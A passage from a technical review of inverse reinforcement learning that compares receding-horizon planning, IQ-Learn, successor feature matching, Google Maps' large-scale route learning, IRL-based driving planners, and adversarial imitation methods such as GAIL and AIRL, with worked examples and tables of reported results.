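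Their algorithm learns a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. At each time step it samples many random control sequences of length K, simulates them from the current state, and weights each one by the exponential of its negative cost. If two sequences have costs of 2 and 4 and the other terms are equal, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The algorithm then compares the weighted sequences with the next K steps of the demonstrations. It lowers the cost of the states the demonstrator visited and raises the cost of the states in its own sequences, as the two terms of the maximum entropy gradient do. Finally, it carries out the first control of the weighted average and moves on one step. It updates the cost at every time step, without first solving the whole task.

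Xu and colleagues tested the choice of K on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with episodes of 1,000 steps. The demonstrator scored about 3,220.

| Steps planned ahead | Final score | Environment steps to stabilise above 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1,100 | never |
| 20 | about 3,072 | under 1 million |
| 100 | about 3,083 | over 10 million |

Looking 20 steps ahead worked nearly as well as looking 100 ahead and took at most a tenth of the computation, while 5 steps were too few to work. The right number of steps presumably depends on how soon an action's consequences appear, which varies by task.

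Without noise, the receding-horizon method performed about as well on most tasks as f-IRL, which matches the distribution of visited states. On Ant, for example, the two reached 86% and 87% of the demonstrator's score. The clearest difference was on a car-racing game with 96-by-96-pixel images as input, where the receding-horizon method reached 40% and f-IRL 9%. On Hopper with strong control noise, f-IRL reached 43% and the receding-horizon method 96%, but the latter had the advantage of modelling the noise explicitly.

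Xu and colleagues also prove that errors grow only linearly with the number of steps, T. If the planned and demonstrated control sequences differ by less than ε at every step, measured by KL divergence, then the distributions of visited states differ by less than T√(ε/2) in total variation distance. That distance can never exceed 1, so for a 1,000-step task the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000002. The bound is better than a quadratic one, but it doesn't explain why the method works on Hopper.

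This approach needs a simulator that can restart from the current state at every time step. It also gives up any guarantee of finding the best plan for the whole task, which may affect the learned reward. Suppose a driver slows down ten steps before a sharp bend. A planner with a five-step horizon doesn't reach the bend from there, so it will slow down only if the learned cost penalises speed on the straight road before it. A planner with a longer horizon would then be penalised for the same danger twice and drive too slowly. Xu and colleagues themselves raise the general concern that local optimisation may tie the learned cost to the planner that produced it.

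### Learning a Q-function instead of a reward

IQ-Learn avoids the nested search by a change of variables. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the soft Bellman equations of maximum entropy IRL. Those equations normally take a reward and produce a Q-function, but we can also rearrange them to take a Q-function and produce a reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

As before, V is the soft maximum of the Q-values, and the policy follows from Q and V. This means one Q-function determines both a reward and the best policy for that reward, so there is no forward problem left to solve.

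The next step is to rewrite the IRL objective. Maximum entropy IRL looks for the reward that maximises the demonstrator's average reward, minus the best average that any policy can achieve (counting its entropy as a bonus), minus a penalty that keeps rewards from becoming too large. The middle term used to need the inner loop. But the best total from a starting state s₀ is just V(s₀), and multiplying by 1 − γ turns a discounted total into an average per step. Substituting for r gives a single problem, which is to choose the Q that maximises

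E[Q(s, a) − γV(s′)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − penalty,

where the first average is over the demonstrated transitions. For a table of Q-values this objective is concave, so it has no false peaks. With continuous actions the sum inside V becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute. Garg and colleagues then train a separate policy network alongside the Q-function, so some alternation returns.

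We can check the change of variables on the earlier example of three routes from A to B, where the shared leg's Q-value and the value at the split were both 0.69. With γ = 1, the formula correctly gives a reward of 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 for the shared leg and 0 for the separate route.

In the first results, with one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on Humanoid, a simulated human figure. The demonstrator scored 5,313, and the best of three rival methods scored 645. IQ-Learn also matched the demonstrator on the Atari game Space Invaders, learning from images with 20 demonstrations. On Hopper, the rewards it recovered correlated at 0.99 with the true ones. However, *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* describes IQ-Learn's training as unstable and uses the published scores for two tasks instead. Ren and colleagues also saw signs of instability in their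 noisy environments.

### Do Q-functions transfer?

A Q-function depends on the environment's dynamics because it includes everything that happens after an action. Suppose one of the two branches after the shared leg closes. The value at the split falls from 0.69 to 0, so drivers should now choose the shared leg half the time, but the old Q-values would still predict two thirds. Replanning with the recovered rewards, which are all 0, would give the correct figure of one half.

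Subtracting γV(s′) removes the old dynamics in principle, but small errors in Q can cause large errors in the recovered reward, because the reward is a small difference between two large numbers. If every step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, then Q and V are both about 100 (leaving out the entropy bonus), and the formula gives 100 − 99 = 1. If the network overestimates Q by 1%, the formula gives 101 − 99 = 2, which is twice the correct reward.

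Swamy and colleagues object to Q-function methods on similar grounds. Such a method uses data to learn the dynamics and then filters them out, which introduces new errors. They also doubt that it would give consistent rewards if the demonstrations came from environments with different dynamics. Ren and colleagues give the example of cars with different wheel friction. They accept that the approach can do well where the dynamics never change, as in language modelling.

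The 2022 maximum-likelihood paper tested transfer directly by learning rewards from one demonstration by a simulated four-legged robot, then using them to train a robot with disabled legs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 320. Policies trained on learned rewards scored −1 with IQ-Learn, 130 with an adversarial method, 156 with f-IRL and 188 with the paper's own method, so even the best reached only 59% of the true-reward score. The paper's method learned a reward that depended only on the state, which makes it less sensitive to the dynamics and may explain part of its lead. IQ-Learn's failure is still hard to dismiss, and Garg and colleagues list the dependence on dynamics as a limitation. The 0.99 correlation on Hopper does not offset this result, because it comes from a different task in an unchanged environment.

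### Keeping the reward but dropping the full solution

The same paper's single-loop algorithm keeps an explicit reward, and its convergence guarantee depends on the policy changing on a faster timescale than the reward. The policy can keep up because each policy update shrinks the remaining error for a fixed reward by a constant factor, while the reward's step size is set smaller for longer planned runs. After K updates, both the policy's average lag and the average squared gradient of the likelihood fall in proportion to 1/√K, so halving them takes four times as many updates.

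The theory assumes that the algorithm can compute the exact soft Q-function of the current policy before each improvement, which is a large calculation in a large environment. The practical version, which produced the paper's good results on robot control, uses a few approximate updates instead. But it has to keep collecting rollouts throughout training, so it doesn't help if the only data available is a fixed set of recordings.

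Newer problems can bring the nested loops back. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu et al., 2026) studies a learner that affects the demonstrator's behaviour, such as a robot that opens doors for a person in a maze while working out where the person is going. The inner loop learns the person's reward, and the outer loop adjusts the robot's behaviour. The person may act differently whenever the robot does, so the algorithm has to collect new demonstrations.

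Mao and colleagues save computation by solving the inner problem only partially and by estimating the outer loop's derivatives more simply. To estimate them, they shift all the parameters at once in a random direction and compare the results. The computation needed for the derivatives then grows in proportion to the episode length H instead of H². But each inner step still needs the joint policy of robot and person under the current rewards, so the forward problem remains.

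### Matching features without a reward

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) goes further by updating the policy to bring its successor features closer to the demonstrator's, without optimising an explicit reward. Successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature from a given state and action onwards, for example the miles of motorway and the number of left turns still to come on a drive.

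As in maximum entropy IRL, matching the features is enough if the reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose there are two features, the demonstrator's expected totals exceed the learner's by 3 and 4, and the weight vector has a length of at most 1. The worst case for the learner is the reward with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which gives the demonstrator a lead of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 in total reward. The algorithm can calculate this worst case directly from the gap in features, so it doesn't need a reward player to search for it.

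The argument holds only if the features can express the demonstrator's reward, which nobody can guarantee without inside knowledge. The paper proposes learning the features along with the policy and reports that this works in its experiments. But the method outputs a policy, so it gives up much of what IRL offers beyond imitation.

### Comparing the methods

The best method depends mainly on what the engineer has access to and what the reward is for. Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER when a simulator can start from any state, HyPER when the dynamics are easy to model, and HyPE when neither is true. HyPER also suits a home robot with many tasks in one kitchen, since the tasks can share a dynamics model. For someone who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere, the last column of the table matters more.

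| Method | What it saves | What it assumes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from the demonstrator's states (MMDP, NRMM, FILTER) | Most of the exploration | A simulator that can start in any state | Protection from quadratic losses, unless ordinary rollouts also have low error |
| Mixing in demonstrations (HyPE, expert bootstrapping) | Rollouts, by a factor of 2 to 18 in Wu and Choudhury's tests | Demonstrations that record actions | Firm guarantees, outside well-structured environments |
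| Mixing in demonstrations with a learned model (HyPER) | Rollouts in the real environment | Dynamics that are easy to model | Accuracy, if the model is wrong |
| Receding-horizon planning | Planning to the end of the task | A simulator that can restart from the current state, and consequences that appear soon | The best overall plan, and possibly a reward that suits other planners |
| IQ-Learn | A separate reward model and the nested search | The same dynamics throughout | Reliable transfer |
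| Single-loop maximum likelihood | A full policy solution for every reward | Continued access to the environment | A guarantee of the best fit when the reward is a neural network |
| Successor feature matching | The reward player | Features that can express the demonstrator's reward | An explicit reward to reuse |

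## Google Maps: inverse reinforcement learning with 200 million states

IRL has worked at very large scale on road networks, with the inner loop still in place. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) set out to learn how people weigh travel time against distance, road surface and other factors when choosing a route. They believe theirs is the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

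Each state is a road segment, each action is a turn onto the next segment, and the episode ends at the destination. The worldwide graph has 200 million states. The demonstrations are trips that people made over two weeks while using Google Maps navigation. Training used 110 million routes, and validation used another 10 million. The average car trip covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters. Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years, or about five days on 100 GPUs.

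### Why learn a reward instead of a policy

The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy table needs separate entries for each destination. A reward table can use the same entries for every destination, because a road is equally bumpy wherever the driver is going. If each of the 200 million segments has three exits and is a possible destination, the reward table has 600 million entries and the policy table has 1.2 × 10¹⁷. A neural network would compress either table, but Barnes and colleagues still cite this extra complexity as their reason for avoiding behavioural cloning and Q-function methods such as IQ-Learn.

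After training, a learned reward also takes less computation per request than a learned policy. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the system computes the reward of every road segment once, in advance, and stores the results. When someone asks for directions, a fast graph search finds the path with the highest total reward. A learned policy would have to run at every junction along the route while the user waited.

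### Dividing and shrinking the graph

Barnes and colleagues split the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each one, in parallel. Each trip belongs to a single region. The regions can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the algorithm has to consider all the reasonable routes between a trip's origin and destination.

Training therefore never involved planning over all 200 million states at once. In the test of graph compression described below, the original graph had 124,402 nodes, fewer than the 300,000 states that Ziebart and colleagues handled in 2008. Much of the increase in scale came from solving many such problems side by side. The regional models also learned local preferences and did worse when tested outside their own regions.

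The next step was to shrink each graph. The software stores a graph as a table with a row for each node and a column for each exit. Nodes with few exits leave empty cells, which still take up memory and computation. Splitting turns a junction with five exits into two nodes. The first keeps two exits and gains a link to the second, which has the other three, so the table needs only three columns. Merging removes nodes with a single exit, where the driver has no choice, and adds their features to the next node. Splitting loses no information, and merging is exact if the reward is linear in the features but only approximate if it is a neural network.

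Merging alone raised the training speed from 0.37 to 0.84 steps per second. Both techniques together raised it to 0.99, 2.7 times the original speed, and accuracy hardly changed.

### Starting from the best path

Maximum entropy IRL sweeps repeatedly over the graph to compute the value of each node, which is the log of the summed exponentials of path rewards. The usual method starts with a value of 0 at the destination and minus infinity everywhere else. Finite values then spread outwards by one segment per sweep, so a node 100 segments away needs at least 100 sweeps to get one.

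Barnes and colleagues' version, MaxEnt++, sets each node's starting value to the reward of its best path to the destination, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm computes with little compute. If three routes have rewards of −2, −3 and −3, the starting value is −2 and the correct value is −1.45. The sweeps then only have to add the contribution of the other routes. This made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

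### Planning carefully for H steps

Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP) starts from the same best-path values but makes only H sweeps. The resulting policy chooses randomly among turns for the first H steps, favouring those with higher values, and then follows the best path to the destination. RHIP therefore accounts for a destination beyond the horizon, whereas some earlier receding-horizon methods assumed zero reward there.

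To update the reward, RHIP starts rollouts from every state on the demonstrated route. It compares rollouts in which the policy chooses the first turn with rollouts that begin with the driver's actual turn. It then raises the reward of segments that appear more often when the rollout begins with the driver's turn, and lowers the reward of segments that appear more often when the policy chooses.

Three older algorithms are special cases of RHIP:

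- With H = 0, it becomes maximum margin planning, which compares the driver's route with the single best route (after adjusting the rewards by a margin).
- With H = 1, it becomes Bayesian IRL, in which the probability of each turn depends on the reward of taking it and following the best path from there.
- With H = ∞, it becomes maximum entropy IRL, which takes every possible path into account.

The earlier example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share a first leg, shows the effect of H. With H = 1, the policy takes the shared leg half the time, because the best path after either first move is equally good. With H = 2, the calculation at the start also includes the extra value of having two routes after the shared leg, so the policy takes that leg with probability 2/3, the maximum entropy answer. Further sweeps change nothing, because there are no more decisions to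 make.

On the real road network, H = 10 gave the highest accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers consider all paths within some horizon and approximate beyond it. That may be true, but the differences in accuracy are too small to be good evidence about how people plan.

### How large were the gains?

A suggested route counts as correct only if it matches the driven route exactly. The global model got 49.6% of car trips right, compared with 42.8% for the baseline, which combines estimated travel time with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues report this 6.8-point difference as a relative gain of 15.9%. Average overlap with the driven route, a less strict measure, rose from 69.1% to 72.1%. The relative gain in accuracy ranged from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto.

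The reported gain for two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, is 24.1%. This figure comes from nine test metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Kolkata and Orlando. Barnes calls it a global figure too, but two-wheeler data wasn't available worldwide.

Results from the same nine areas are the best evidence of where the improvement came from. The table shows the percentage of car trips that each combination of algorithm and reward model got exactly right. The hand-tuned baseline scored 42.7%.

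| Reward model | Maximum margin (H = 0) | Bayesian IRL (H = 1) | Maximum entropy (H = ∞) | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in road features | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| One parameter per segment | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Network plus one parameter per segment | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

The reward model mattered much more than the algorithm. Replacing the linear reward with one parameter per segment added at least about 4 points in every column, while replacing maximum entropy IRL with RHIP always added less than 1 point. Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are adjustments to individual road segments, since the neural networks have only 144,000 parameters across all the regions.

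Some of these adjustments correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, and the system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers used the road anyway, so IRL learned a large positive adjustment for that segment. This correction is useful for a map company, but it doesn't show how drivers feel about gates, and it won't help on a road that nobody has driven yet.

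RHIP's lead in accuracy over the next-best IRL method is also less certain than it first appears, and much less convincing than its gain in speed. The lead was 0.23 percentage points for cars, which Barnes and colleagues describe as a 0.4% gain, and 0.18 points for two-wheelers. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.122, so neither result meets the conventional threshold of 0.05. Barnes and colleagues count both as significant by using a threshold of 0.122. They reasonably argue that their test is conservative, because it ignores that both methods were scored on the same trips. But RHIP also had an extra setting to tune, the horizon, and they describe only a training set and an evaluation set. If they tuned on the evaluation trips, that would favour RHIP slightly.

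The demonstrators were using navigation, so many of them were presumably following Google's advice. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that routes selected by a platform don't necessarily reveal what the population prefers. Google's advice probably helped the baseline in the comparison, if the baseline resembles the system that gave the advice. The learned reward may also partly reproduce Google's earlier suggestions. A live experiment could separate people's preferences from Google's influence, but Barnes mentions "intuitive wins" in live tests without giving figures. Outsiders can't check the results because the trip data is private.

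### What didn't work

Maximum entropy IRL sometimes failed to converge, and its training loss spiked when rewards came close to zero. Both problems arise because it sums over all paths to the destination, including paths that loop. Suppose every segment has three exits and every move has a reward of −c. Leaving aside the few paths that reach the destination, each extra step triples the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by exp(−c), so their total weight changes by a factor of 3 × exp(−c). With c = 1.2, the factor is 0.90 and the sum is finite, but with c = 1, the factor is 1.10 and the sum is infinite.

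Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, in which the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of exponentiated rewards replaces the factor. They managed the problem by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. RHIP with a finite horizon avoids the problem because it never sums over paths of unlimited length.

Several attempts to speed up the calculations also failed:

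- Arnoldi iteration, a standard method for finding eigenvectors, was accurate near the destination but not further away. The exponentiated values shrink so fast with distance that the method even returned negative numbers, which have no logarithm.
- Solving directly for the visit frequencies was faster on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes, but gave no benefit on larger ones.
- Storing only the exits that exist, instead of a table with empty cells, was 50 times slower in a test on the city of Bekasi.

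They also rejected the simplest way to scale, which is to learn to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests. The route the driver took is often not among them, so ranking them could not produce it.

### Why road networks are a favourable case

On a road map, the dynamics are known and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best path exactly, which removes the two main obstacles in the inner loop. Trips are also short enough to fit inside a region, and millions of people provide demonstrations as they travel.

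Barnes and colleagues say that MaxEnt++ and RHIP extend to any problem where maximum entropy IRL is appropriate and the best-path values are quick to compute. That excludes most of the robot tasks in the previous sections, where finding a good path takes most of the computation. The study is therefore strong evidence that a large number of states doesn't in itself prevent IRL from working, but weak evidence about environments without a fast planner.

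It also tests only a limited kind of transfer, to new destinations on the same roads. Tran and colleagues describe a 2023 study that predicted Shanghai taxi routes to destinations left out of training, but they find little evidence that models transfer between road networks or predict accurately after real interventions, such as a new toll.

### From choosing roads to driving on them

Self-driving cars have to plan among other moving vehicles, where no exact planner exists. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a system from the company Motional that instead ranks a short list of options, the approach that failed for routes. DriveIRL generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories, discards those that fail a safety check, and picks the one with the highest learned reward. The maximum entropy formula then sums over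 only those candidates, so learning the reward becomes a classification problem with no inner loop. The researchers trained a small network, with about 88,700 parameters, on more than 500 hours of human driving and tested it in traffic on the Las Vegas Strip.

A short list works better here because the system mostly chooses a speed profile along a known lane for the next few seconds. Even so, *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that DriveIRL sometimes proposed only inappropriate trajectories, and that its safety driver had to take over several times.

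TreeIRL, their successor system, generates better candidates by searching. It chooses among five rates of change in acceleration every half second for eight seconds, so there are 5¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹, possible sequences. A tree search tries 400 of the more promising continuations in about 10 milliseconds and passes 100 candidates to a reward model trained on 1,360 hours of driving. Tomov and colleagues tested TreeIRL on more than 500 miles of real roads around Las Vegas and found that it had the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness among the planners they compared.

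TreeIRL controls only the car's speed, and its search uses a second, hand-written reward with fixed penalties for collisions, harsh acceleration and driving below the speed limit. TreeIRL then uses the learned reward to select the most human-like of the trajectories the search favoured. Engineers therefore still set the main trade-off between safety and progress by hand, and IRL mostly refines driving style.

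## Adversarial imitation and its instability in high-dimensional environments

Unlike road networks, robot arms and video games rarely come with a map or a fast planner, so an algorithm has to run a policy to find out how the policy behaves. Adversarial imitation is a popular way to learn in such environments. It trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and computes the policy's reward from the discriminator's output. This works well in simulated robot control, where a state is at most a few hundred numbers, but it has often failed when the input is an image.

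### Guided cost learning

Adversarial imitation grew out of a sampling problem in maximum entropy IRL, which requires computing Z, the sum of exp(R) over all paths. If there are too many paths to add up, an algorithm can estimate Z by running a policy that takes path τ with probability q(τ) and averaging exp(R(τ))/q(τ) over the rollouts. Dividing by q corrects for how often the policy takes each path.

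How well this works depends on the policy used for sampling. In the earlier two-route example, the final rewards of 0.69 and −0.69 make exp(R) equal to 2 for the left route and 0.5 for the right, so Z is 2.5. A policy that goes left 80% of the time gives 2/0.8 = 2.5 on a left trip and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 on a right trip, so one trip is enough to estimate Z. A policy that goes left 1% of the time gives 200 on one trip in a hundred and about 0.5 on the others, so an estimate from ten trips will usually be about 0.5. The ideal sampling policy is the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, which is what the inner loop used to compute.

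*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore improved the policy and the cost (the negative of the reward) together. The algorithm collects a few rollouts, updates the cost using all the samples so far, improves the policy a little, and repeats. The authors represented the cost with a neural network and tested the method on a real robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations in which a person moved the robot's arm by hand. The robot learned to place a plate in a dish rack with a 100% success rate and to pour almonds into a cup with an 84.7% success rate. An older method that sampled from a fixed distribution had success rates of 0% and 10% on these tasks.

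"Guided Cost Learning" was less successful at learning a cost than at learning a policy. A new policy trained from scratch on the learned pouring cost succeeded only 34% of the time. The cost explained the demonstrations only near states that the original policy had visited during training. The paper also reports an attempt to learn costs directly from pixels, but the problem was "too underdetermined to succeed". For the pouring task, the camera images were instead compressed into a few features with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code.

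### From guided cost learning to GAIL

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces samples such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is a GAN whose generator is the policy and whose discriminator has the form

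D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = exp(R(τ))/Z.

They hoped this form would make training more stable because the best p is always the demonstrator's own distribution over paths, whereas the best ordinary discriminator changes whenever the generator does.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from a different question, which is why anyone who only wants to imitate should learn a reward at all. They proved that running IRL and then reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy that visits states and actions about as often as the demonstrator does. The penalty on the reward determines how the method measures the difference between the two. For one choice of penalty, a discriminator can estimate that difference, and this gives their algorithm, GAIL. Each round has four steps:

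1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator D(s, a) to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator.
3. Convert D into a reward. GAIL uses −log(1 − D), which is high when the discriminator takes the learner for the demonstrator.
4. Improve the policy with a small reinforcement learning step on this reward, then go back to step 1.

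On Humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size Ho and Ermon tested, while behavioral cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On other difficult control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70%, though cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task. Training GAIL took about as many interactions with the environment as training the demonstrators with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

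### What remains when imitation succeeds

Once the policy behaves just like the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. GAIL's reward is then the same everywhere, so a new policy could learn nothing from it.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to keep a reward. Its discriminator is

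D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where π is the current policy and f is a neural network. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. The training loop is otherwise the same as GAIL's.

In the two-route example, the driver goes left on 80% of trips. If the discriminator is fully trained, exp(f) equals the driver's probability of taking each route.

| Stage | Route | π | exp(f) | D | Reward, f − log π |
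|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy improves | Left | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Before the policy improves | Right | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.92 |
| After the policy improves | Left | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After the policy improves | Right | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |

The policy's training signal falls to zero, as it should, but f is still −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. The gap of 1.39 is the same one that maximum entropy IRL found earlier. GAIL's discriminator would also go from 0.62 and 0.29 to 0.50 for both actions, but GAIL has no separate f to keep. When decisions depend on each other, f also includes effects of the environment's dynamics, and AIRL needs further conditions to recover a reward that transfers.

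As an imitation method, AIRL did about as well as GAIL. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,239 on Ant, GAIL 1,359 and the demonstrator 1,538. On HalfCheetah, they scored 1,840, 1,643 and 1,811, respectively. Fu and colleagues also implemented the GAN form of guided cost learning, which judges whole trajectories. With the same number of samples, it failed on all but the simplest of four tasks because its estimates varied too much and its discriminator easily overfitted. So the more stable form that Finn and Christiano's group had hoped for didn't work until Fu and colleagues applied it to single steps.

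### Why training goes wrong

The policy has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. Suppose one discriminator update raises the reward by 0.1 everywhere. In episodes of fixed length, this doesn't change which policy is best. But with 100 steps to go, the total future reward has risen by 10, while the network that predicts this total still outputs the old value. Any action the policy has just taken therefore looks 10 points better than expected, so the policy update reinforces it whether it was good or bad.

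The discriminator can also forget what it learned earlier. If a driving policy leaves the road early in training, for example, the discriminator learns to penalise this. Once the policy stays on the road, new rollouts no longer include the mistake, so nothing maintains the penalty. The final reward may then do no harm to the policy trained with it but mislead a new policy trained from scratch. Fu and colleagues describe this kind of forgetting, and it fits the drop from 84.7% to 34% in the pouring task.

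Overfitting is a particular danger with images. Eight driving demonstrations of 1,024 frames each contain 8,192 frames, and 13 bits are enough to identify any one of them. A discriminator with a large image network could memorise them all, or rely on a detail such as the colour of the sky. It would then give a low score to good driving under a different sky.

A discriminator that separates expert from learner behaviour too well also gives the learner poor feedback. Suppose it assigns D = 0.001 to one clumsy action and D = 0.002 to a slightly better one. GAIL's rewards for the two actions differ by only 0.001, while AIRL's differ by 0.69. This larger difference helps only if the discriminator ranks bad actions meaningfully, and an overfitted discriminator's ranking may be mostly noise.

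Rewards in video games can also change abruptly, as when a shot that hits a target scores but one a pixel to the side does not. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) gives the related example of a player who avoids an obstacle by veering sharply left or right. A reward network trained on both choices in similar states may reward them about equally, and the resulting policy may veer a little each way and crash. To avoid this, the network has to learn a sharp boundary between the states that call for left and those that call for right, which is harder to represent than a smooth reward such as forward speed.

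Finally, the reward formula can favour long or short episodes regardless of the demonstrations. Suppose a one-legged robot can stand still for 1,000 steps with D = 0.1, or hop convincingly for 10 steps with D = 0.5 and then fall, which ends the episode. GAIL's reward is always positive, so standing earns more (105) than hopping (7). With log D as the reward, which is always negative, standing earns −2,303 and hopping −7, so the robot does better by falling quickly. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) identified this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and proposed removing it by treating the end of an episode as an extra state with its own learned reward.

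### The video-game experiments

Tucker and colleagues tested whether AIRL could learn from images. The state in Humanoid, one of the harder robot control tasks, has only 376 numbers, while an Atari state, after the usual preprocessing, has 28,224 (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels). Reinforcement learning with the true reward already beat humans on 70% of Atari games, but no IRL algorithm had reached human level on any of them.

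Their baseline was AIRL with image-processing networks for both the policy and the reward. They then made three changes:

- They trained the discriminator on the last several rollouts instead of only the latest one, which had just 1,024 steps.
- They rescaled the rewards to a fixed mean and spread after every discriminator update. This removes shifts such as the 0.1 in the example above, but not changes in which actions score best.
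- In some runs, they gave the reward network a short code from an autoencoder instead of the raw image. Ordinary autoencoders tended to lose small objects such as the ball in Pong, so they designed one that assigns each pixel to one of a few types of object. The policy still received the full image.

The demonstrations were eight episodes from a policy trained on the true reward. The simpler test was Catcher, in which a paddle catches falling blocks. The best versions performed nearly as well as the demonstrator, and most of the improvement came from the larger discriminator dataset. The autoencoder made no difference, and the results of every version varied widely.

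Enduro, an Atari racing game, was much harder. The road curves, the player has to avoid other cars, and the colours of the cars and background change over time. The baseline scored zero, the same as a random policy. With the larger dataset, the versions with and without the autoencoder both scored some points, while the demonstrator scored over 400. The learned policies accelerated and mostly stayed on the road, but they hadn't learned to avoid other cars.

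Tucker and colleagues also tested for overfitting directly, by showing the discriminator new episodes from the same demonstrator. If the discriminator attributes more than half of them to the learner, it has overfitted to the eight episodes it trained on. The threshold is lenient, because a good discriminator should misattribute far fewer than half while the learner still plays badly. Larger datasets greatly reduced the error rate in both games. In Enduro, the autoencoder with 1,024 frames did better on this test than raw images with about 16,000.

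Yet dataset size affected the Enduro scores more than the autoencoder did, so overfitting can't fully explain the failure. The paper's statement that the autoencoder "substantially improved performance" is also hard to reconcile with its own game results.

The games' rewards are also unlikely to be too complex for a neural network. As Tucker and colleagues note, another group had already learned rewards for Atari games in 2017 by asking people which of two clips was better, and the resulting policies mostly matched those trained on the true reward. The difficulty lies more in inferring the reward from a few demonstrations while the policy is still changing. IQ-Learn later succeeded on Space Invaders without a discriminator.

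### Remedies and their measured effects

One group of remedies limits what the discriminator can do. A gradient penalty discourages its output from changing too steeply with the input, and spectral normalisation caps how much each layer can amplify its input. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) limits how much information about each observation the discriminator can use. With a tight enough limit, the discriminator can't identify individual frames and has to rely on broader differences. The paper reports learning movement skills, such as running, from raw video, with much better results than earlier adversarial methods. Tucker and colleagues suggested trying the bottleneck on Atari games.

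Limiting the discriminator's steepness may make it worse at representing a reward that changes abruptly, which could aggravate another of the problems with video games. The best comparison of the methods doesn't show whether this happens, because it includes no tasks with images.

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared more than 50 design choices by training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robot tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task. They varied most settings randomly and simultaneously, so their conclusions depend less on one lucky configuration than those of smaller studies.

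Spectral normalisation did best overall, but gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse. Dropout randomly sets some of the network's values to zero, and weight decay keeps its weights small. Both are standard techniques, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen them in earlier work on adversarial imitation. On the four easiest tasks, good settings gave excellent results without any of these techniques. This contradicts an earlier study, which tested one configuration and concluded that gradient penalties were necessary. The techniques mattered more on Humanoid and on tasks with a robotic hand, so they may well matter for images too.

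The table shows some other findings.

| Design choice | What Orsini and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Data for the discriminator | Keeping as many old rollouts as possible worked best |
| Learning from old rollouts as well as new ones | Necessary for learning with few interactions |
| Learning rate of the discriminator | With little other restraint on the discriminator, the best rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's |
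| Scaling of the inputs | Often mattered more than the choice of algorithm, but could help or hurt |
| Starting from a cloned policy | Very small gain on most tasks |
| Adding demonstrations to the policy's training data | Very small gain, and harmful on Humanoid |

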